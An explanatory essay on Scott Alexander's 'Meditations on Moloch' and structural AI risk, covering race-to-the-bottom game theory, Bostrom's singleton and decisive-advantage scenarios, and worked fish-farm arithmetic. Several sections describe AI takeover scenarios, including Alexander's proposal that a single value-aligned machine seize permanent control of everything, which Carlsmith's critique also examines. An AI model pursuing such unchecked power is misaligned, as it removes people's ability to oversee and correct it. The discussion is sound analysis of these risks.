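# "Meditations on Moloch" and race-to-the-bottom essays as accounts of structural AI risk

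## Coordination failure, and the AI risks it is used to explain

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved would prefer to change but no one can change alone. For example, when the front rows at a concert stand up to see better, the rows behind them have to stand too, and soon the whole audience is standing with much the same view as before. Everyone would rather sit, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

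People who discuss artificial intelligence often call this kind of outcome Moloch, after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. He applied it to competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value, and he expected advanced technology to make such competition much worse.

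The essay's influence came through its readers, some of whom worked on AI risk, rather than through any new theorem or data. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, urged people to read it in a post of his own, *Moloch*, and wrote that the institute might do some research on the idea. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, one reader wrote that much of what is wrong with the world is the fault of no one, and that having a word for this had fundamentally changed their view of the world. Another reader was confused by the essay and asked what the first had got from it. These comments are too few to measure the essay's influence, but "the fault of no one" fairly describes what people worried about AI found in it, which was a way to explain how things could go badly wrong without a villain.

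The older phrase "race to the bottom" describes many of the same situations. It means competition in which each party lowers a standard because its rivals do or might, and it commonly describes governments that cut taxes and regulations for fear of losing firms to a neighbour. A common worry about AI developers is that they will similarly cut the months they spend testing a model because their rivals do or might. Such a race usually ends in a coordination failure for the racers, but it need not be bad for everybody else. When two petrol stations keep undercutting each other, both would like higher prices and neither can raise them alone, but motorists benefit from the lower prices.

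### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the traditional version, two prisoners decide whether to betray each other. In the version below, two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully (cooperate) or cut the testing short and release it sooner (defect). The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

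| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 from testing and 4 from cutting, because cutting lets it reach customers first. If B cuts, A gets 1 from testing and 2 from cutting. A does better by cutting in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so they finish with 2 each when they could have had 3. Explaining this to them would not help, since both can already read the table. A promise would not help either, because each gains by breaking it. A regulator could help by fining any developer that cuts testing. If the fine is larger than 1, each company does better by testing fully whatever its rival does, so both test and neither pays the fine.

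The table assumes that both developers prefer the top-left cell to the bottom-right one. If most of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the two companies, the developers may be content to race. The public then has a problem with the industry as a whole, and neither developer is seeking an agreement with the other. The developers may also be playing a different game, such as a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best for a player who expects the other to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma shows how sensible choices can add up to a bad result, but whether AI developers are in one depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

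### One system or many

The story of AI danger most familiar to readers in 2014 had little to do with coordination failure. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same summer as Alexander's essay, was mainly about a machine far more intelligent than people. In the usual telling, one group builds a system that can improve its own design. The system soon outstrips its makers, gains more power than anyone can resist, and uses it to pursue a goal that its makers specified badly. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He thought humans had one advantage, which was that they would move first and choose the conditions under which the machine starts.

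Competition can make this story more likely, but even a careful group with no rivals could get the goal wrong.

It does need one project to pull far ahead of the others. Bostrom calls that lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) hosted a long argument about whether such a lead was plausible. Joshua Fox cited the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down large empires. Others answered that the Spaniards had many local allies and had brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity.

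The participants also argued about an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them, Diego Caleiro, thought this too high, because a project could steal wealth or seize a few critical assets without outproducing anyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a firm growing rich through AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to confiscate other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one group a decisive lead, particularly if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

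If Christiano was right, the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. A sudden jump favours a unipolar scenario, with one dominant power, while gradual progress that rivals can match favours a multipolar scenario, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and compete. Bostrom's book discussed multipolar scenarios much more briefly than unipolar ones, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years that multipolar scenarios were more likely.

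Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already named the unipolar end state a singleton, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. Bostrom even allowed for a self-enforcing moral code, if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that everybody else found it worthwhile to join. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

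According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could also prevent competition from driving a population's evolution toward a terrible outcome. In the terms of the table above, a singleton is an authority that can fine any player in the world.

Bostrom was just as clear about the dangers of a singleton. When a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours can serve as models for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Someone who mainly fears a powerful system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to want many centres of power, while someone who mainly fears destructive competition has a reason to want one. Alexander sided with the latter, and his proposed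 remedy, which he called a Gardener, is a singleton that promotes human values.

### Structural risk

By the late 2010s, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that somebody used AI to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. Accidents meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division left out a great deal. It directs attention to the last step before the harm, where there is a culprit to punish or a machine to repair, but they argued that the causes often lie further back, in the incentives and circumstances that led people to take the risk. They called for adding a structural perspective to the other two, and "structural risk" has become the usual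 name for this kind of danger.

They tell the perspectives apart by asking what would have had to be different to prevent the harm. In a case of misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access, and in an accident, it is an engineer's competence or caution. In a structural case, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

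In their account, AI can change the incentives people face, and existing incentives can also change how people build AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example of AI's effect on incentives is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state feels secure as long as it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, the state might doubt that it could, and in a crisis even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, and it could start without one malfunctioning. They did not claim to know how plausible this was.

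Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the other direction with a real case. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a purely technical accident. By their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take the risk would have remained.

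The case is good evidence that commercial pressure can affect even a safety setting. It fits the avalanche comparison less well, because one company could have left the brake on, and the person killed would probably have lived. Much of the pressure also came from inside Uber, where a team feared for its own survival. The structural reading is stronger when applied to the whole industry, where the question is whether another firm would have taken the same risk if Uber had been more careful and fallen behind. The crash alone cannot answer that.

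Within one country, the remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe is much like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma. Legislatures, agencies and courts set rules that bind every competitor, provided regulators have the money and skill to do so. No such authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An adversary could say the same about the United States. They still consider agreement possible, and point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

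Critics of dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse disagree about which third category to add. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant took the post's author to be most worried about negligence, meaning disasters that nobody intends but that somebody had a duty to prevent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliners even though they call them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That implication is convenient for a company that has cut corners, but incentives can explain why an engineer switched off a brake without making the decision reasonable.

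### Two claims under one name

People who invoke Moloch in connection with AI tend to have one of two claims in mind, and often run them together.

The first is that competition makes developers careless. Companies or countries that fear losing a race test less, release sooner and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The harm then comes from a faulty system or from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not want. This is the Uber case on a larger scale. It is also compatible with the story of 2014, because a careless race can end with one misaligned system in control of everything.

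The second claim is that competition among AI systems, or among firms that AI systems run, displaces human interests. This can happen even if no developer is careless and every system does just what its owner asks. If firms that hand their decisions to AI outcompete firms that keep people in charge, owners who would prefer to keep people in charge have to follow or go out of business. In time, the economy may have little use for human workers and respond little to what humans want. This can only happen in a multipolar scenario.

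A recent textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), keeps the two apart, though it doesn't mention Moloch. It divides AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and puts race dynamics in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", which make all the other risks more likely and more severe. The claim about careless developers belongs with the amplifiers. The displacement of human interests is closest to the systemic risks, which can emerge from the way AI fits into society without any single system behaving badly. Grey and Segerie add that the categories overlap in practice, and these two can as well, since a firm in a hurry may both skip its testing and hand over its decisions to AI.

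The distinction matters most for remedies. A cheap and reliable way to make AI systems do what their owners want would make careless developers much less of a worry, because there would be less safety work to skimp on. Displacement would be just as worrying, perhaps more so, since obedient systems are easier to put in charge of a firm. Similarly, an agreement among developers to test for longer would help with carelessness but do very little about what happens once well-tested systems are competing in every market.

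The two claims also need different evidence. The first depends on whether developers lower their standards when a rival is close behind, and whether they can stop. The second depends on whether competition strips away everything that does not help a competitor win, which is Alexander's boldest claim and the one his critics dispute most. The following cases test each claim, beginning with the essay that joined them.

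## The 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch"

One version of Alexander's essay opens with three things he had been reading that month: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Moloch passage of Ginsberg's "Howl", and "On Gnon" by Nick Land, a philosopher who admires the competitive forces that Alexander fears. He thought the three writers had each grasped part of the same idea. He took most of his material on AI from Bostrom and the name Moloch from Ginsberg, and he argued against Land. He also scattered lines of the poem through a long discussion of economics, evolution and government, which can make the argument hard to follow.

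### Where the name comes from

Ginsberg mourns the "best minds" of his generation in the first part of "Howl" and blames "Moloch" for destroying them in the second. EBSCO's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* describes this Moloch as the god for whom parents burned their children. In a session transcribed as *Georgian Court Q & A* (2024), Ginsberg told an audience that Moloch was a Canaanite god of brass, with goat horns and seven furnaces in his belly, and that Leviticus forbids sacrificing to him. An article in the journal Historical Materialism draws on Ginsberg's notes to trace the word to a film by Fritz Lang, and the image to drug-induced visions of a San Francisco hotel. It treats Ginsberg's Moloch as representing capitalism as a whole, including its industry and its military state.

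Alexander agreed that capitalism was a big part of Moloch but thought it didn't quite fit. In the poem, Moloch's fate is "a cloud of sexless hydrogen", which would be an odd fate for an economic system. Alexander's own examples include arms races and cancer, so he needed a wider meaning. He found it in the bargain behind child sacrifice, in which a parent gives up a child for victory in war. In his telling, Moloch always makes the same offer: "throw what you love most into the flames, and I can grant you power".

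### A system that everyone hates

Alexander introduced his question with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that, if it is what they want. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop."

To show why people might be unable to stop, Alexander imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Each citizen obeys because he expects the others to obey, and to kill him if he stops. They would also kill a neighbour who spared him. The country needs no dictator, and its leaders may hate the arrangement as much as anyone. Alexander took the idea of a dystopia without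 a dictator from a passing remark by Bostrom.

Unlike in most of the essay's later cases, nobody in this country gains from the shocks. If all the citizens stopped on the same morning and each knew that the others had stopped, none would have a reason to start again. A trustworthy announcement might be enough to end the shocks, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to enforce the promise to cooperate. Alexander used "multipolar trap" for both situations.

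He knew that no ancient demon keeps such systems going, but he thought "Moloch" was a powerful answer because imagining a single being in charge "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". A real tyrant's subjects could ask what he wanted, bargain with him or overthrow him. The country of electric shocks has no such ruler, which readers notice when the name prompts them to look for a culprit.

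On top of a tall building in Las Vegas, Alexander had what he called the closest he had come to a mystical vision. He could think of no philosophy that would recommend putting forty-storey indoor copies of ancient cities in the middle of a desert. They were built because quirks in the human brain and in local regulation made each builder slightly richer than people who didn't build. He compared institutions to rivers, whose courses follow the shape of the land rather than anyone's plan for beauty or navigation.

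Some readers took the personification as central to the essay. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's selection of excerpts, puts the passage about agents first and labels it the premise. The name was also easy to extend. A wiki entry on GreaterWrong, which mirrors LessWrong, uses the adjective "Molochian" for scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with their peers, though none ends up with more money. Biologists, economists and political scientists might each have had their own term for this kind of situation, and Alexander gave them a memorable shared one.

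The same device can make people seem more helpless than they are. Alexander wrote that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter". That is true of a firm that would go bankrupt if it paid its workers slightly more, but many firms could afford to pay more.

### The examples and the principle behind them

Alexander gave ten main examples. In each, competitors gain an advantage by giving something up, and the advantage disappears once their rivals do the same.

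| Example | What each competitor tries to gain | What they lose between them |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A better result than cooperation gives | The result both would prefer |
| Dollar auction | A one-dollar note | As much as ten dollars |
| Fish farms sharing a lake | The money a filter costs | Clean water |
| Rats on an island | Food and surviving young | Art, and later all restraint |
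| Garment makers | Lower prices than their rivals | Decent pay and conditions |
| Families buying houses | A home near good schools | Time with children and financial security |
| The first farming peoples | Strength against their neighbours | Perhaps a healthier and happier life as hunter-gatherers |
| Arms races | Safety from invasion | Money for health, schools and infrastructure |
| Cancer | More copies of the cell | The body that keeps every cell alive |
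| Governments courting business | Firms and jobs | Tax revenue and regulation |

The dollar auction is the least familiar of these. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the runner-up also has to pay what he bid. Suppose one person bids 95 cents and a rival then bids a dollar. The first bidder loses 95 cents if he stops but only 5 cents if he wins at $1.05, so he bids again. His rival reasons the same way, and the price can climb to ten dollars through bids that each made sense.

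The rat example matters most to the rest of the essay. A few rats arrive on an island full of food, where they relax, eat and make art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand, which is as many as it can feed, and from then on some of each generation must starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, and after enough generations no rat makes art. A sect that takes up cannibalism may spread in the same way. A sect that limits couples to two children, to relieve the overcrowding, disappears because the others outbreed it. Even rats who only argue for saving the island's nuts lose ground, because they could have spent that time eating.

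Alexander moved freely between competitors who change their behaviour and competitors who die and are replaced. Families bidding for houses can see what their rivals are doing and copy it because they fear being left behind. Among the rats, the artists die out even if no rat decides that art is worthless or notices them disappearing. The difference matters when someone proposes restraint, because a family might persuade its neighbours to stop bidding, but a population of rats loses its restraint as the rats that practise it die, whatever any of them believes.

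He then added four cases where an outside force, usually social stigma, holds competition back. These cause lasting waste but not starvation. Students choose colleges for their prestige because employers hire by prestige. Scientists and journals stay with weak statistical methods because whoever switches first will publish duller results. Officials keep subsidies for corporations because they want campaign donations. Members of Congress please their own districts at the expense of the others, so by Alexander's figures, only 9% of Americans liked Congress, while 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person.

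Some of these traps look easier to escape than Alexander allowed. A scientist risks almost nothing in her own career by praising colleagues who use stricter methods than average. If enough of her peers do the same, the standard can rise gradually without anyone having to make a large change before the others.

Alexander drew one principle from the whole list. Competitors are trying to get more of something, which he called X, and a chance comes up to get more X by giving up some other value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest die out. Once all the survivors have taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

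In the garment example, one owner cuts wages, lowers his prices and wins customers from his competitors, who must then cut wages too or go out of business. Each surviving firm ends up with roughly the market share it began with, but the workers are poorer. An owner who regrets this cannot raise wages by himself, because his prices would go up and his customers would leave. The argument holds only if competition is harsh enough to ruin him and higher wages bring him no offsetting benefit. If better-paid workers made better clothes, he might lose nothing by paying them more.

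### Why the world is not like the island

People still make art and many firms pay decent wages, so something must be holding the process back. Alexander gave three "bad reasons" for this and one good one.

Alexander's first bad reason was spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they could want, until others arrive and breed and the food runs out. Alexander thought humanity was living through a similar period of plenty, because technology had raised the number of people the Earth could support much faster than the population had grown. As long as that lasts, people can spend time on music and philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't. He called this period "the dream time", a name he borrowed from Robin Hanson.

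Physical limits also restrain the race to the bottom. Cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point, since a slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get very little work out of them. Alexander cited John Moes, a historian of slavery, who argued that owners in the ancient world often paid slaves wages, treated them well and let them buy their freedom, because an owner who can't watch a skilled worker all day does better by sharing the profits. Pregnancy imposes another limit, since a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each one.

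The third bad reason is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans. However ruthless its rivals are, the plantation can't let the coffee get too bad, or the Americans won't buy it, and it can't let wages fall too low, or the Ethiopians won't work there. Politicians similarly have to please voters. Alexander counts this among civilisation's greatest advances and says it is why capitalist democracies have done so much better than other systems.

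He also thought it fragile. The plantation might discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers, who don't know about it. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for every job. Someone might invent a robot that picks coffee better than people. The plantation might stand in the habitat of a rare bird that neither its customers nor its workers care about. In each case profit conflicts with human welfare, and the owner has to choose profit.

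These three restraints are "bad" because they depend on luck. Coordination is the good one because people can build it on purpose. Alexander described it as requiring agreements and some means of enforcing them. A government has laws and police, and a school has rules against cheating and teachers who punish it. Students who shun cheats are also enforcing a rule. Guilds, religions, friendships and criminal gangs can all coordinate people in the same way.

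But the people who run these institutions also compete, for votes, money and promotion, and can fall into traps of their own. The United States responds by dividing power among several levels and branches of government. Saudi Arabia, as Alexander put it, puts one man in charge of everything. Alexander thought people dismissed the case for monarchy too quickly. In theory, a monarch (his example was the emperor Caligula) has already won every competition and can act for the good of the whole, but the country then depends on the monarch's whims.

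Readers objected that no real king is in that position. He needs generals, officials and courtiers to carry out his orders, and must keep them happy or lose his throne. A dictator such as Stalin was competing all his life. If these readers are right, no human being can hold the post Alexander described, which helps explain why he eventually proposed a machine for it.

### What technology changes

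Each step of the principle begins with a new chance to trade something away, and Alexander pointed out that technology creates such chances. Countries could not race to build nuclear weapons until someone invented them. He concluded that sufficiently advanced technology would weaken all four of his restraints, although he was less certain about coordination.

Technology would remove physical limits first. Drugs could keep a slave awake and calm, satellite tracking could stop him from escaping, and a robot would need neither food nor sleep. Digital minds would also remove the limit on reproduction, because they could copy themselves as fast as they could find hardware. A population that can double in minutes would soon use up any spare resources, which technology had so far supplied. Unless everyone agreed to ban such copying, those who copied themselves would outnumber those who held back.

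The link between profit and human wants would break more gradually. Once robots can do everything a person of below-average intelligence can do, better and cheaper, employers have no reason to hire that person. As robots improve, the same happens to people of average intelligence and then to the most intelligent. People without wages have little to spend, so they soon stop mattering as customers too. A few robot owners might do well for a time. This passage is the closest the essay comes to claiming that AI could displace human interests even if it does exactly what its owners ask.

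People could still vote, but Alexander expected propaganda to improve faster than their ability to resist it. Politicians could then win by persuading voters rather than serving them.

Alexander saw arguments both ways on coordination. The internet helps people find allies and organise, but it also lets them trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. He expected the world to regret this after enough disasters with weapons. His last worry was that coordination works only when those who want order have more than half of the force on their side, and a superintelligent machine would have more than half by itself.

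### How the essay says AI could end badly

Alexander saw two possible outcomes of all this. He associated fear of the first with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In Yudkowsky's well-known example, a superintelligent machine has the goal of making paper clips and turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or the means of making them. Alexander called this "the ultimate trap", though it isn't a multipolar trap in his own sense because the machine has no competitors. By his account, it would happen because the machine's makers weren't clever enough to give it the right goal.

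The other was a future that Hanson had described, in which software copies of human brains (emulations, or "ems") do most of the work. Ems can copy themselves, so their numbers grow until most of them earn barely enough to keep running. They can also edit their own minds. An em that removes its taste for music or its love of family can work more, and under enough pressure the ems that don't do this will die out. This resembles the island of rats, except that ems can remove their own values without waiting for generations to pass.

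Alexander had argued with Hanson about this in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), posted seventeen days before the essay on Moloch. He wrote that Hanson tended to think this future was not necessarily so bad, and that he himself tended to think Hanson was crazy. He was "pretty sure" that such competition among minds that can edit themselves must strip away everything that isn't productive. An agent might occasionally accept a smaller income on principle, he wrote, but such agents would lose out and go extinct. He did not try to prove this, and told readers to challenge him in the comments.

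The same post quotes a passage from Bostrom's book about an even bleaker possibility, that competitors might do better without consciousness. There could then be a society richer and more intricate than anything on Earth in which nobody is aware of anything, and so nobody benefits. Bostrom called this "a Disneyland with no children", and "Meditations on Moloch" treats consciousness as the last thing sacrificed to competition.

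Alexander suggested a strange way out of this in the earlier post. An economy of tiny, fast agents running on reflex might look from outside like a new kind of physics. Patterns could form in it, some might copy themselves, and over a very long time these might evolve into living things with minds. He warned that the second half of the post had fallen into "total crackpottery" and should have been a science fiction story. Although he is best known for describing a future of ruinous competition, he also remarked in passing that he thought a singleton more likely than any of this.

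Alexander's essay also has little to do with the idea, now often attached to it, that rivalry makes AI developers careless. Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong through ignorance, and Hanson's ems suffer from competition among themselves. Neither story involves a company that cuts its testing because a rival is about to release a product. Alexander did not tell that story, though a reader can easily derive it from his general principle, with market share as X and testing as the value that developers give up.

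### Why a local garden is not enough

Before giving his remedy, Alexander responded to writers who had drawn other conclusions from the same forces. Land used "Gnon", a rearranged abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", to mean the hard rules by which some societies survive and others collapse, and he wanted people to obey it. Alexander replied that obedience would gain people nothing. Evolution produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and nothing about such a process protects those who obey it. He thought Land had missed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. If that is right, there is no reason to expect the winner of a contest among powerful machines to care about anything people would recognise as good.

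Warg Franklin, another blogger, proposed taming these forces rather than obeying them. He thought a well-run society with strong traditions and a central authority could keep markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas working for human ends. Alexander admired this proposal more than almost anything else he had read on the subject, but he expected it to fail. If one country bans research on dangerous weapons and advanced AI and others don't, it can lose to them, join them, or spend more and more of its wealth on defending itself. Alexander did not believe that any wall could keep out foreign armies, goods and ideas forever.

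This step best explains the scale of his remedy. An authority that covers only part of the world still has to compete with others. A government can make fish farmers install filters because it has power over every fish farm, and Alexander wanted an authority with that kind of power over everything. He wrote, "The opposite of a trap is a garden", and argued that the only way to save human values was to install a Gardener "over the entire universe" to promote them.

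Alexander thought *Superintelligence* showed how a single machine might end competition. If it improved its own design fast enough, it could get so far ahead that it could suppress all rivals permanently. If several competing systems improved themselves this fast at once, he wrote, people would be "super-doomed". Bostrom had presented a dominant machine mainly as a danger. Alexander agreed that it was dangerous but also thought it was the only way out, because a machine that shared human values could protect them from every rival.

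The essay most associated with the dangers of many competing powers therefore ends by calling for a single one. Citing it as a warning against letting any company or country dominate AI gets its conclusion backwards. Its remedy also depends on a forecast that was disputed at the time. If AI improves gradually and rivals keep pace, as Paul Christiano expected, no system will get far enough ahead to become the Gardener, so Alexander's solution will be unavailable and the problem he describes will remain.

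The ending surprised some readers who had enjoyed the rest. In its notes to one episode, the podcast Very Bad Wizards called the essay a comprehensive account of coordination problems, then asked why Alexander had to "go transhumanist at the end". Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits, and Alexander happily admitted to being one. But he also needed something like this to complete his argument, because he had already said that governments are subject to the same pressures as everyone else and that technology would eventually defeat ordinary restraints. Anyone who accepts both claims will find it hard to argue that better regulation is enough.

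### The risk of tyranny

Midway through the essay, Alexander acknowledged the danger of central control, describing a trade-off between tyranny and a lack of coordination. A society can put someone in charge who sees the whole picture, "but then you risk Stalin", or it can do without central authority and fall into every trap that competition creates. He ended the passage by saying that people would have to hold their noses and admit that the problem was really hard.

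In *When "yang" goes wrong*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) noticed that the difficulty had vanished by the last pages of Alexander's essay. He used "yang" for the urge to control things and "yin" for the willingness to let them be. On his reading, Alexander had chosen yang and was ready to risk Stalin, "at least substantially". Carlsmith's essay is part of a series about how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or to share it.

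Alexander could reply, though he does not spell this out, that his trade-off concerned human rulers, with their whims and enemies, whereas a Gardener promotes human values by definition, so anything that behaved like Stalin would not be one. But the definition doesn't help anyone build a Gardener, or check that they have built one before it takes control. A slightly wrong set of values would be just as permanent as the right one. Someone would also have to decide whose values count as human values, and Alexander did not discuss how.

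Carlsmith's deeper worry is that the Gardener resembles the paper-clip machine. People describe the machine as bad because it is greedy for resources and wants to rule everything, but the Gardener would rule everything too. Apart from their goals, the two behave in much the same way, so someone who objects to the machine's pursuit of power has to explain why the same pursuit is acceptable in a good cause. Carlsmith pointed out that parts of Western intellectual culture distrust people who seek great power even when they promise to do good with it, and that the crimes of the twentieth century amply justify this distrust. Checks and balances, individual rights and open societies are partly a response to such experience, but they are easy to overlook in a theory where the world contains only agents with goals who compete for resources.

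Alexander allowed that wanting power comes in degrees. Someone who would accept power if it came legitimately and without harming anyone is very different from someone who is actively trying to become a dictator. He joked that he wouldn't object if somebody offered him the job of ruling the universe, which puts him in the first group. Installing a Gardener before anyone else can install something worse is a much more active pursuit of power than accepting such an offer.

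Carlsmith did not conclude that control is always the greater danger. He shares much of Yudkowsky's concern about AI, thinks governments should ban people from making biological weapons in their basements, and would accept similar rules for AI if the same reasoning applied. He complained that arguments about central control often depend on temperament rather than facts. He listed several factual questions about Alexander's story that still needed examining, including how much of a handicap goodness is in a competition and where the present economy would go if nobody steered it.

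Alexander also asked how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than human ones. Yudkowsky generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If he is right, several superintelligent systems might make and keep the bargains that people fail to make, and the case Alexander called "super-doomed" need not lead to endless competition. But this would do little for humans unless the bargains included them.

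## The fish-farm example and what real commons show

The fish farms are the easiest of the essay's ten examples to check, because Alexander gave the numbers. He took the story from an older piece, which he later reposted on his blog as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), and he wrote that he increasingly saw the story as the core of his objection to libertarianism. His numbers show why no farmer will act alone, but they also allow several ways out that he did not mention.

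### The sums

A thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Waste from an unfiltered farm costs every farm on the lake, including that one, $1 a month. A filter stops all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run.

If k farms have no filter, pollution costs every farm k dollars. A farmer with a filter then earns 1,000 − 300 − k, or 700 − k, and a farmer without one earns 1,000 − k.

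| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 699 | $1 | $301 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Suppose k farms are unfiltered, and a farmer who earns 700 − k dollars switches off his filter. There are now k + 1 unfiltered farms, so he earns 1,000 − (k + 1), or 999 − k. He gains $299 however many of his neighbours filter. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and once they have all switched off their filters, they each earn nothing.

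He bears very little of the damage he causes. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, while his 999 neighbours lose $999 between them. Each time somebody does this, the farmers as a group are $700 a month worse off, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players.

The row for 300 farms shows why the decline is hard to stop early. At that point a farmer without a filter still earns $700, as much as if everyone filtered. Those who quit are therefore worse off than before only once their number passes 300. In Alexander's story, a farmer called Steve quits first and calls for a pact only after 400 have disconnected, when his profit has dropped to $600. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the others gradually copy him.

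### Fines and contracts

The story ends there in the essay, but in the FAQ Steve then declares himself King of the Lake and threatens to use force against anyone who doesn't filter. Later in the essay, Alexander said that a government could easily solve the problem, but he didn't work out how much force it would need or what the farmers could do without a government.

A fine of more than $299 a month would be enough, because it makes quitting a loss for every farmer, whatever the others do. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten each month, the fine has to exceed $2,990. The farmers can afford the inspectors, since clean water is worth a total of $700,000 a month to them.

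Libertarians often suggest selling a shared resource to private owners. Alexander replied that dividing the lake into plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. He is right about plots, but a single owner of the whole lake would run every filter, since each costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of damage.

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, proposed another solution in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, his example-by-example reply to the essay. The farmers sign a contract that takes effect only once all thousand have signed, and a court then fines anyone who breaks it. Mike can no longer stay out and benefit from the others' pact, because there is no pact without his signature, so he has to choose between earning $700 and earning nothing.

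The contract stops Mike, but it also gives every farmer a veto. A farmer could refuse to sign unless the other 999 each paid him almost $700 a month. Ricón saw this and pointed out that such a payment would change who gets the money without changing the total. He thought a court might settle this by treating the lake as common property. But the bargaining could also break down and leave everyone with nothing. If the contract instead takes effect with 900 signatures, no single farmer has a veto, but a hundred can stay out and earn $900 a month while those who signed earn $600.

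Ricón's contract is an answer to the claim that people inside the trap can't get out. But it relies on a court that can collect fines, so it supports Alexander's older point that somebody has to enforce the agreement.

### How many farmers are enough

A pact can work without everyone joining. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied situations like this one and asked how small a group could be and still gain by cooperating, even if nobody else did.

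If m farmers filter, there are 1,000 − m unfiltered farms, and each of the m earns 700 − (1,000 − m), which is m − 300. With 300 members they earn nothing, just as they would if nobody filtered. With 301 they earn $1 each, so 301 is the minimum coalition. The other 699 farmers earn $301 each without filtering. The members may resent that, but they are still better off than if nobody filtered.

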